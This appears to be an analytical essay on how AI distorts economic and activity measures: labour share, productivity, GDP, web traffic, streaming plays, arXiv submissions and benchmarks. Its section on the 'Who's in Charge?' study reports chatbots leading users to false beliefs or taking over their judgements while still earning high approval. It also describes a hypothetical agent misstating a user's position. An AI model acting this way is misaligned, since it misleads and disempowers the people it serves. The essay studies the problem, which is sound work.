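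Capital ownership is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

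Returns on capital would probably differ between rich and poor, too. When poorer people own an asset, it is often a house, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or run data centres. Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality would become extreme without a steeply progressive global tax on capital.

Modest redistribution could be enough to protect workers' welfare. When compute owners earn 9,900 units and workers earn 100, a 5% tax on the owners' income would raise 495 units, and giving that to workers would lift their income to 595. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund that gives people a stake in the growing share of income from capital, and cites Alaska's Permanent Fund as an existing model.

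Influence is harder to redistribute than income. A strike by half the workforce would cut output by a quarter when compute is 100, but by only 0.5% when compute is 9,900. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". A universal income would not restore this bargaining power, and its recipients would depend on whoever decided whether to keep paying it.

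Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the taxes that fund modern governments may become irrelevant one after another as AI transforms the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that no longer depends on workers' taxes has less reason to respond to voters, a problem already seen in oil-funded states.

Owning shares could give people more influence than receiving payments, if the shares came with votes and people used them. A national fund might leave the votes with officials or fund managers and give citizens only the dividends. Duvenaud warns that even direct ownership is safe only as long as other people respect property. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi writes that Trammell and Patel's argument also implicitly depends on people remaining able to make sensible investment decisions in a world of much more capable machines.

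## What productivity and income statistics show in 2026

American statistics for 2026 look a little like the early stages of Restrepo's model, in which output keeps growing while wages stand still. Businesses are producing more per hour of work, and workers are receiving the smallest share of business output since records began in 1947. Neither fact shows that AI is responsible, and both statistics can move in unexpected ways when machines take over work from people.

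### How labour productivity and the labour share work

Labour productivity is output per hour of human work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked. The headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which account for about 76% of GDP, and excludes government, non-profit institutions and households. According to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the hours come mainly from a survey of employers. The bureau subtracts paid time off, adds off-the-clock work, and includes self-employed people and unpaid family workers.

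Only people's hours go into the denominator. If a server does work that a firm sells, the sale adds to output, but the server's running time adds nothing to hours. In the notation of the earlier model, if each unit of human activity takes an hour,

productivity = (h + a)/h = 1 + a/h.

In the earlier example, where human activity falls from 100 units to 60 and machines add 60, productivity doubles. If machines add only 20 units, output falls by 20%, but productivity still rises by a third. Productivity rises whenever machines replace any of the lost human work, even if the economy produces less overall. People who have lost their jobs don't lower the average, because productivity is output divided by hours worked and they no longer work any.

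Average output per hour can also rise without technology making anyone more productive. If one worker produces $20 of goods an hour and another produces $10, they average $15. If the second loses her job, the average rises to $20, even though total output has fallen by a third. AI could raise the average in this way if the first people it displaces are inexperienced workers who produce less than their colleagues.

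The labour share is workers' total compensation divided by the value of output at current prices. Compensation includes benefits as well as wages. Self-employed people's income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their business, and the bureau has no direct way to separate the two. It assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Dividing both compensation and output by hours gives

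labour share = hourly compensation ÷ (price × productivity).

So the share falls when prices and productivity together grow faster than hourly pay, even if that pay is rising.

### The American record

US productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The rise within the quarter was about 0.9%. Quarterly rates vary widely, from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, so growth over a full year is a better guide. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

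Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. That matches the average since 1947 and is faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. If machines were already taking over a large part of the economy's work, growth would probably be above its long-run average.

Hours have not fallen either. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.5% and hours by 0.2%, so productivity rose because output grew, not because lay-offs reduced hours. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes businesses as getting more out of roughly the same amount of labour. Weekly claims for unemployment benefit had also dropped to multi-decade lows by December, though a hiring freeze would not show up in those claims.

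The labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). If workers still received their 2000 share, their compensation would be about a fifth higher for the same output.

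Early estimates of the share are not very precise. Indeed Hiring Lab first reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but by June Quartz (2026) was reporting 53.7%. The bureau lowered its second-quarter figure from 52.9% to 52.8% after a month. A revision of 0.4 percentage points is about half the size of the fall between the two quarters, so analysts should be careful with any single quarter's record. The fall since 2000 is far too large for such revisions to explain.

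The share probably fell again in the third quarter. Unit labour costs, which are hourly compensation divided by productivity, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. The labour share equals unit labour costs divided by prices, so it must have fallen unless businesses' prices dropped at least as fast. If those prices rose at an annual rate of 3%, the share would now be about 52.3%.

A broader measure has also reached a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is GDP added up from incomes, so this measure covers the whole economy. Employees are on course to receive less than half of it in 2026, for the first year since records began in 1929. The 52.8% and 49.6% figures measure different things, so the gap between them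 does not show a sudden loss. The broader measure leaves out what self-employed people earn by working. Its denominator also includes the estimated rental value of homes that people own and live in, which involves very little paid work.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' remark that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. But in the bureau's series the share held fairly steady for only about half a century, and it left that range well before chatbots were widely used.

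### How much of this is AI

The timing of the decline is the best reason to doubt that AI caused most of it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least six of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were lost before companies could buy generative AI.

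Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, makes a similar argument about productivity in an interview for *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). He attributes the gains mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, investment in equipment and tighter cost control, including less hiring because firms had overhired after the pandemic. He thinks AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate profits further in a few large companies. Indeed Hiring Lab is more open to a role for AI, listing its early effects as one possible cause of the gains, alongside greater efficiency and better allocation of workers between jobs.

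Other explanations don't depend on new technology. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes much of the long decline to weaker unions and the loss of well-paid manufacturing jobs to other countries. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, also emphasises lost bargaining power. Phillips adds that employers were competing hard for staff during the pandemic and that workers' position has worsened markedly since. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli finds that the rate of return on capital was higher after the pandemic than before it. A step up like this fits a change in bargaining or pricing power better than the gradual spread of a technology. This evidence isn't conclusive, since generative AI arrived soon after the pandemic.

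Any effect of AI is most likely to appear in the most recent falls, because companies now use it much more. The bureau's figures show how pay, productivity and prices changed as the share fell. The changes below are annual rates for nonfarm businesses, and the last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Quarter | Hourly compensation | Productivity | Output prices | Labour share (approximate) |
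|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +6.2% | +5.2% | +4.1% | −3% |
| Q4 2025 | +3.7% | +1.6% | +3.3% | −1% |
| Q1 2026 | +2.1% | +0.8% | +5.1% | −4% |
| Q2 2026 | +2.7% | +1.4% | +7.0% | −5% |

The record low in labor's share of income in mid-2026 probably owes more to inflation than to AI. If AI were lowering the share by letting firms produce more with the same staff, the biggest falls should come when productivity is growing fastest, but the two biggest falls in these four quarters came when it was growing slowest. Prices rose quickly in those two quarters, and pay didn't keep up. Roytburg mentions oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer. When prices jump, the value of output rises at once, while wages adjust later or not at all.

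AI could still be having some effect. If a few suppliers of chips or computing services face little competition and charge very high prices, AI could reduce the labour share through those prices without replacing any workers. Four quarters is also very little data. The third quarter of 2026 seems to fit the productivity explanation better, since output per hour grew 3.6% while unit labour costs fell.

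In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and even some evidence that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also mentioned signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. Both can be true, because a loss of junior jobs in a few occupations may not show up in a national total.

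### Why the labour share cannot identify the cause

Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, a labour share of 60%. If it buys machines, lays off a sixth of its workers and still sells $100 of goods, wages fall to $50 and the labour share falls to 50%. If instead its main competitor closes and it raises its prices by 20%, with the same workers on the same pay, sales rise to $120 and the labour share is again 50%. The share would also fall to 50% if the firm broke its union and cut everyone's pay by a sixth.

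These cases cannot be told apart from the labour share alone. Data on hours worked would distinguish the lay-offs from the other two, and data on prices would distinguish the closed competitor from the broken union. Even a fall in hours would not show whether AI or other automation had replaced the workers, since firms were automating long before they had AI. To identify an effect of AI, an economist would look for larger falls in pay and employment in occupations where firms had adopted it than in otherwise similar ones.

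The labour share can also miss displacement that does happen. If a company replaces 50 clerks with software and spends the savings on salaries for five new engineers, total compensation doesn't change. The labour share stays level even though 45 fewer people have jobs, because it doesn't depend on how pay is divided among workers.

Productivity is no better for identifying the cause. The bureau says its measure reflects the joint effects of many influences, including technology, investment, management, workers' skill and how fully firms use their capacity. Changes in capacity use make productivity move with the business cycle. Firms often keep staff through a slow period because hiring again is expensive, so when orders recover, the same people produce more and output per hour rises without new technology. Comparing whole business cycles removes much of this effect, but a full cycle takes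 years.

Daco's account offers only limited reassurance about the future, because he doubts that the labour share has a floor, even at 50%, as long as gains keep going to the owners of capital and a small number of firms. A few technology companies also received most of the early gains in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages followed. Wages may not follow this time if machines can operate without people, as in Restrepo's long run. Past declines in the labour share are little help in predicting whether that will happen.

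### Imported AI servers

So far the concern has been that output statistics look healthy while workers receive less. GDP also has nearly the opposite problem, because it can poorly reflect how much AI is doing.

Imported equipment is a first source of confusion. If an American company buys a $100 million server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so the net effect is zero. The subtraction is correct because GDP measures what a country produces, and the server was made elsewhere.

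Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. Through 2023 they had been about $50 billion a year. The 2026 figure is about 1.4% of GDP. Anyone who used GDP growth to judge how quickly companies were installing AI would miss all of these imports, while someone who looked only at investment would greatly overestimate American output.

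Imported servers add to GDP once they help produce something that a customer in the United States or abroad pays for. If they do work that employees used to do, they can both raise productivity and lower the labour share. Spending on imported servers may therefore be an earlier sign than GDP of a change in who does the work, though companies can also buy equipment that earns less than they hoped.

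### AI output without a price

GDP values most things at what buyers pay for them, so when a chatbot answers a question for free, there is no sale to record, however useful the answer is. If someone stops paying a tax adviser $300 and uses a free chatbot instead, recorded spending falls by $300. The person may have an equally good tax return and $300 to spend on something else. If they spend it, GDP recovers, but the chatbot's work still isn't counted.

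When a company uses AI internally to help make a product it sells, the AI's contribution is already included in the product's price, so adding it to GDP again would count it twice. The contribution shows up as profit, higher pay or a lower price for customers. The accounts don't list it separately, because the company didn't buy the AI from anyone, so a saving from AI may look exactly like a saving from better management.

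National accountants treat software that firms write for themselves as investment and value it mainly at what it cost to make, which until recently meant programmers' pay. If AI lets a company write the same program for half the money, the accounts may record half as much investment, even though the company has just as much software. An indicator based on costs is unusually dependent on human participation, since it falls when people stop doing the work, whether or not the result is any worse.

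In May 2026, Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure AI's output directly. They estimated American AI output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy. After adjusting for quality, they found that it was growing by about 2,600% a year, or about 27-fold.

The two figures are so different because a quality adjustment counts a better product as a larger quantity of the product. In general,

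growth in quality-adjusted output = growth in spending ÷ change in the price of a fixed quality.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that spending on AI triples in a year while the price of having AI do a given task to a given standard falls to a ninth. A dollar now buys nine times as much, so quality-adjusted output is 3 × 9 = 27 times larger. Statisticians have made similar adjustments for computers for decades. Without these adjustments, a much faster computer at the same price would count as no improvement.

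The adjustment is useful for tracking how much work machines can do, but it doesn't measure welfare. If $250 billion of output grew 27-fold for two years running, it would be worth about $180 trillion at the original prices, more than five times the whole American economy, but nobody would be five times better off. The calculation values every additional unit at the old price, which was set when AI was scarce and people used it for the tasks they cared about most. Later units go to less valuable tasks, which people only use AI for once it is cheap.

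The figure also leaves out people's losses. If AI does a translator's job, the total includes the AI's output but does not subtract the translator's lost income. In the notation of the earlier model, the estimate concerns the machine part, a, and provides very little information about W.

### Satellite accounts

Korinek and McKelvey propose that governments keep satellite accounts for AI. A satellite account supplements the main national accounts by covering an activity they measure poorly. The United States already has one for tourism, because tourists' spending is otherwise scattered across hotels, airlines and restaurants. AI is similarly hard to measure because its output is spread over many industries and some of it has no price. A separate account would let statisticians try different methods without changing GDP, which governments use for taxes, budgets and comparisons over time.

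The hardest choice would be how to value free output. Statisticians could use the price of a comparable paid service, but many people who use a free chatbot wouldn't pay for one, so this would probably overstate its value to them. They could instead use the cost of the computing, which is easier to observe, but this could understate the value because an answer that costs a fraction of a cent to produce may save someone an afternoon.

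Adding free output could also make the labour share harder to interpret. Suppose workers receive 53 of every 100 units of output, and statisticians then add 10 units for free AI services. If none of these count as compensation, the labour share falls from 53% to 48%, even though no one's pay has changed and workers may be among those who benefit most from the services. A satellite account would therefore need to record who receives AI's output as well as how much there is.

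## Traffic, plays, ratings and other counts of human activity

Websites, music services and publishers often judge their performance by counting events instead of money, and software records those events. When someone opens a web page, their browser sends a request to a server, which adds a line to its log. The line usually contains the time, the page requested, the device's network address, the page that linked there (the referrer) and a short text identifying the browser (the user agent). A crawler that requests the same page produces the same kind of line. It can also copy an ordinary browser's user agent, and the server cannot reliably check whether the user agent is genuine.

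A music app reports to the service that an account has played a track, typically once the track has run for about 30 seconds, whether or not anybody is listening. An advertising system logs an impression when code in a page loads an ad. A stricter industry standard counts a display ad as viewable only if at least half of it is on screen for a second, which excludes ads at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolled down. But a program that controls a real browser can meet this standard by scrolling to the ad and waiting a second.

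All these records show what a device or an account did. The analyst has to infer that a person was behind it, and that inference becomes less reliable as more of the activity is automated.

### How much web traffic is automated

Thales (2026), a French technology and defence company, reports that automated traffic made up 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025. Bad bots, such as those that try to take over people's accounts, produced 40% of the total, harmless automation, including search engines and AI crawlers, produced 13%, and people produced the remaining 47%. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from Thales's web security subsidiary, puts the automated share at 51% in 2024. Bad bots accounted for the whole increase, as their share rose from 37% to 40%.

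According to Thales' *2026 Bad Bot Report* (2026), these numbers come from a full year of bot activity analysed by the company's own teams, who investigate and block attacks for clients. Thales sells protection against bots, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Its clients also probably attract more bots than the average website, since sites with more bots have more reason to pay for protection. The share for the whole web may therefore be lower.

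*Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) also puts bots at roughly half of web requests. The researchers are academics, but they give the figure as background to a new detection method, so it is weak confirmation. The method needs only ordinary server logs and combines the user agent with evidence from the favicon. Browsers fetch this small icon to display in a tab, but simple crawlers have no use for it.

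Bots' share of traffic depends on what one counts. At the Wikimedia Foundation, they make up 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve, according to Petrillo and Müller. People tend to read popular pages, which are copied to servers near them. Crawlers visit any address they find, including obscure pages that only the main data centres can supply.

The human share of web traffic can fall even when people browse as much as before. Bot traffic needs to grow by only about 8% to lower that share from 49% to 47%. To find out whether people are leaving a site, its owner needs to count human visitors separately.

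### Wikimedia's revised page views

Wikimedia's count of human traffic was badly wrong for part of 2025. The Foundation has long labelled crawlers that identify themselves. It later added a class for suspected bots that do not, as Wikimedia's *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic* describes. It counts all remaining traffic as human, including any bots that get past both filters.

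Wikimedia's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025) is the log of an investigation into an unexpected rise in readership statistics. In May 2025, page views counted as human were 9% higher than a year earlier. In Brazil they had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion. Brazil also appeared to have 300 million devices visiting Wikimedia's sites, more than the United States and more than Brazil's population of just over 210 million. Wikipedia's human page views average about 15 billion a month, so the extra 1.2 billion from Brazil could account for nearly all the worldwide rise.

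Most of the Brazilian visits had no referrer, and the devices had no cookies, the small files that a site leaves in a returning visitor's browser. But the visits lacked the usual sign of bots, which is traffic from cloud computing providers. Only 1% of the supposedly human traffic from Brazil came from these providers, compared with 99% in a previous surge from Singapore.

The filter missed the bots for two reasons. It grouped requests into "actors" by a signature that depended partly on the user agent, and these bots used so many user agents that a single operation looked like many occasional readers. The filter also accepted any actor with fewer than ten page views as human before it applied its other tests, one of which would have flagged anyone viewing more than 30 pages a minute. A bot that opened nine pages in ten seconds, a rate of 54 pages a minute, never reached that test.

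Wikimedia's engineers first planned to move the speed test to the front. Then they noticed that the bots were requesting many "diff" pages, which compare two versions of an article. Few readers open these, but a crawler that follows every link on a page will find them. When different actors made repeated diff requests for the same article within a short time, the engineers collected their network addresses and treated traffic from those addresses as automated.

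They tried the rule on two days. On 12 April, before the surge, it removed 3–4% of the traffic counted as human. On 25 May, at the peak, it removed about 85%, which brought the traffic down to roughly the April level. The 85% figure cannot be worldwide, because worldwide views had risen by only 9%. It does fit Brazil, where removing 82% of May's views would bring them back to the previous year's level.

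The 3–4% is harder to interpret. It could be bots that had been counted as readers in the April figures, or real readers whom the new rule misclassified. The engineers spent the following weeks testing for such mistakes, then put a revised rule into use and began recalculating the earlier months.

The 8% fall in human page views that the Foundation reported in October is based on the corrected figures. If the 2024 level was 100, the original count was about 109 and the revised one 92, so around one in six of the views first counted as human came from bots. This is approximate because the 9% rise is for May alone and the 8% fall covers several months.

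The error was discovered because the bots concentrated on one country. If they had spread their visits across countries in proportion to normal readership, the 9% growth would have looked like good news. In another case, Wikimedia staff found that spikes in human traffic matched the shape of spikes in traffic already flagged as automated, which suggested that the filter had caught part of a botnet and missed most of it. Organisations with fewer engineers may notice much later. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed institutions with online collections and found that many had not realised bot traffic was growing until it knocked their sites offline.

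Once the figures had been corrected, people could ask why readers were leaving. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington finding that Google's AI summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Search supplies only some of Wikipedia's visits, so an effect of that size would explain only part of an 8% fall.

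The new rule will eventually stop working because crawlers can skip the diff pages. Wikimedia's *KAPOW* describes a further project to rebuild the detection system with more signals.

### Music streaming

Machines can both make and play the songs on a streaming service. Deezer, a French streaming company, has software that detects AI-generated tracks, and its figures can be used to examine machine-made songs and machine plays separately.

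In April 2025, about 18% of the tracks uploaded to Deezer each day were AI-generated, or roughly 20,000, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By January 2026 the figure was 60,000 a day, or 39%, and by April it was over 44%, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. These numbers imply that uploads of other tracks rose only slightly, from about 91,000 a day in April 2025 to 94,000 in January 2026. Total uploads grew by nearly 40% over the same period, almost entirely because of AI, so they would have overstated the growth in music made by people.

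AI-generated tracks receive only 1–3% of plays, and Deezer classifies around 85% of those plays as fraudulent, so genuine plays of AI music are less than half a percent of the total. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Manuel Moussallam of Deezer had wondered whether AI music was a new niche genre, or whether younger listeners were switching to it. Deezer took the tracks out of its automated and edited playlists to see how many people would still seek them out, and found that about 70% of the plays were fraudulent.

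Removing the tracks from playlists also raises the fraudulent share, because people who would have enjoyed an AI song never come across it and genuine plays fall. The 85% figure is good evidence that few people look for this music on Deezer, but weaker evidence that listeners would dislike it.

Most fraudulent plays on Deezer are of music not made by AI. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all plays on the service were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks had 1–3% of plays and 85% of those were fake, they accounted for about a tenth to a third of the fraud.

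People fake plays because plays earn money. WIPO explains that a streaming service pays royalties from a finite pool of revenue, so whatever a fraudster takes reduces what is left for everyone else. Michael Smith of North Carolina, for example, used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and played them through thousands of accounts he had set up. According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors said he needed so many songs because a streaming platform would notice an abnormal number of plays of any one song. A billion plays would make a single song one of the biggest hits in the world, but spread over 200,000 songs they come to only 5,000 each.

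Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. The charge carries up to five years in prison, and the court set sentencing for 29 July. His songs had billions of plays but hardly any musicians or listeners. Unlike the firms that automate to cut costs, he gamed the count deliberately, and AI made that easier by supplying enough cheap songs to hide the fake plays among.

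### Papers submitted to arXiv

Counts of contributions have a similar problem even when nobody is committing fraud. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, often before a journal has reviewed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two.

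The growth is fastest in artificial intelligence. 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled overall. arXiv's staff complain of thin papers on very narrow questions and of "salami papers", in which researchers split one piece of work into several. Splitting work this way raises the number of submissions without adding any research.

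On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. Boboris's explanation is unusual because it openly states an assumption about human participation. Before AI, Boboris said, there was "an easily discernible, practical limit" to how quickly somebody could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain, and arXiv is using the cap as a stopgap while it works out what to do.

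Submissions to the preprint server rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, despite its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The average rise over the previous two years was about 3% a month, so a single month cannot show whether the cap slowed submissions. Most researchers probably submit fewer than two papers a month and would not notice the limit. Co-authors can also take turns to submit.

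The cap makes the submission count slightly more informative about people. If nobody may submit more than twice, 42,152 submissions must come from at least 21,076 submitters. Before October there was no such minimum. The count still doesn't show how much of each paper a person wrote or even read.

The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to the whole approach. She argues that someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight is still doing human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Under the cap, she writes, the amount of science entering the record depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much science researchers are doing. Her own post mixes human and AI work. She dictated her grievances to Claude, had it organise them into a draft, then argued with it and revised the draft where she disagreed.

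Her argument is persuasive for work like that. If a researcher really chose the question and checked the answer, a paper that took three days is as much theirs as one that took three months. But submission counts don't distinguish those papers from ones nobody checked. The speed that makes her kind of research attractive also makes careful checking harder. arXiv's staff and moderators received almost 9,000 support tickets from September's submissions.

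### Conversations that users rate highly

Even a count that included only human activity would not be a good measure of whether people's interests are being served, because someone can be present, active and apparently pleased while the activity harms them.

*Who's in Charge?* provides the best evidence of this from AI chatbots. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and three co-authors analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the others, from none to severe, on three kinds of risk:

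- that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs,
- that the user was handing moral judgements to the AI,
- that the user was handing over decisions or actions that depended on their own values.

The ratings describe only potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person valued or did afterwards. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, since random guesses among four levels would pass it at least half the time.

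Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so an average over all conversations is weighted heavily toward people getting help with code.

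Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018%, often by sending a partner or relative a message the AI had written. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

To see what users thought of such exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Approval was still above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average where they had acted or made judgements against their own values, probably because the signs of this included expressions of regret. Ratings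 seem to have reflected harm only when users noticed it.

People chose whether to leave a rating, and they may have had other parts of the conversation in mind. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer, and some may have found real comfort in a conversation that carried a risk. Still, the study shows that a high approval rate is poor evidence that users are being well served, at least in personal conversations.

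This matters beyond product reviews because AI companies use people's preferences in training. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers by how good people would probably find them. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgement. Choosing by its scores did not change the rate of such answers much, so the model neither reproduced the pattern in the raw ratings nor corrected for it.

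Counts of activity can be even more misleading than ratings. Some of the most dependent users consulted Claude in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". A company that judged its chatbot by messages per user would count these people among its most engaged customers.

### Containment rates in customer service

Customer service departments that use chatbots or automated phone lines often track the containment rate, the proportion of contacts that end without a transfer to staff. Managers like the measure because staff time is expensive and transfers are easy to log. But the simplest version of the rate counts a frustrated caller who hangs up as a success, because that caller was never transferred.

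Suppose 1,000 people call a company in a week. The automated system solves 450 of their problems, 300 callers get through to staff, and 250 give up. The containment rate, which is the share of calls that don't reach staff, is 70%. The company then hides the option to speak to a person behind two more menus. Transfers fall to 200, and 350 callers now give up. The containment rate rises to 80%, although the system still solves only 450 problems and 100 more people go without help.

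In this example, every caller is real and the company has counted them all correctly. The count used to be safer to rely on because, without an automated system, a person had to answer the phone and would usually find out what the caller wanted. When the system ends the call, the company may know only that the line disconnected.

Counting all hang-ups as failures would also be wrong, because someone who calls to hear their bank balance can hang up as soon as they have heard it. A company can get a more accurate count by checking whether the customer contacts it again about the same problem within a week or so, though this misses customers who give up for good or take their business elsewhere. It can also ask a random sample of callers, including those who hung up early, whether the system solved their problem.

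### When an agent visits on someone's behalf

Machine visits have so far not counted as human activity, but AI agents increasingly browse at a person's request. If someone asks an agent to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon, its visits to hotel websites reflect that person's wishes. A hotel that excluded these visits from its statistics would underestimate demand for its rooms.

There is good reason not to treat all automated traffic alike. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, the Thales report now puts AI agents in a separate category from good and bad bots, though legitimate and malicious automation are hard to tell apart when both use the same channels. Wikimedia plans to label page fetches by selected AI agents in its page-view data so that analysts can study them separately. The plan relies on agents identifying themselves in the user-agent string, and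 it leaves open whether to class such fetches as a type of crawling.

Even with perfect labels, an agent's visits would not be equivalent to a person's. Someone choosing a hotel might look at five pages, while an agent might look at 200. If half of all customers switched to agents, page views would rise about twentyfold without any extra bookings. Agents also do not become Wikipedia editors, and advertisers gain little from showing them ads. An agent's visits can serve the person who sent it very well without supporting the site.

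How well an agent serves someone depends on how closely it follows their wishes. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a person who wants to protect a forest from a local development but is short of time, so they ask an AI to write to the authorities. If the letter misstates their position, it works against them, even though they understood the facts and knew what they wanted. Delegation is not harmful in itself, and the same study does not count someone as disempowered just because they use GPS and have forgotten how to navigate by the stars. They still decide where to go and can tell whether they have arrived. Someone whose agent picks a hotel can judge the room on arrival, but they may never learn which hotels the agent ruled out or why.

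## Benchmark scores, grades and what people can do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. Usually the model receives a complete question and answers it alone, and a program or an expert marks the answer. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right.

Before anyone benefits from that ability, a person usually has to ask the question with the facts the model needs, understand the answer, check whether to trust it, and act on it. Suppose a model gets 95% of complete questions right, and a person manages each of those four steps 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole process succeeds in 0.95 × 0.8⁴, or 39%, of cases. A model that scored 99% would raise this only to 41%, but raising one of the human steps to 95% would bring it to 46%.

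Exams for people have a similar gap, though a smaller one. A medical student who passes a written exam has usually also spent time with patients, so the mark is a fair proxy for skills the exam doesn't test. This relies on the participation assumption that a person who had been through the training sat the exam. A model can get the same mark without those skills.

Several benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 the company's new model had scored 98% on Tier 4 and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. When several models score that high, they differ by only one or two problems.

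Researchers can write harder tests. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures still open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody has to judge whether a proof is right. A score on this kind of mathematics comes close to measuring something useful, but most people who ask a chatbot about a headache or a lease have no automatic way to check the answer.

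### Medical advice

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues that tested models with and without human users. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* reports that three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested without users.

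The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. According to Gulf Today's *Artificial intelligence chatbots give bad health advice reveals new research* (2026), chatbot users identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

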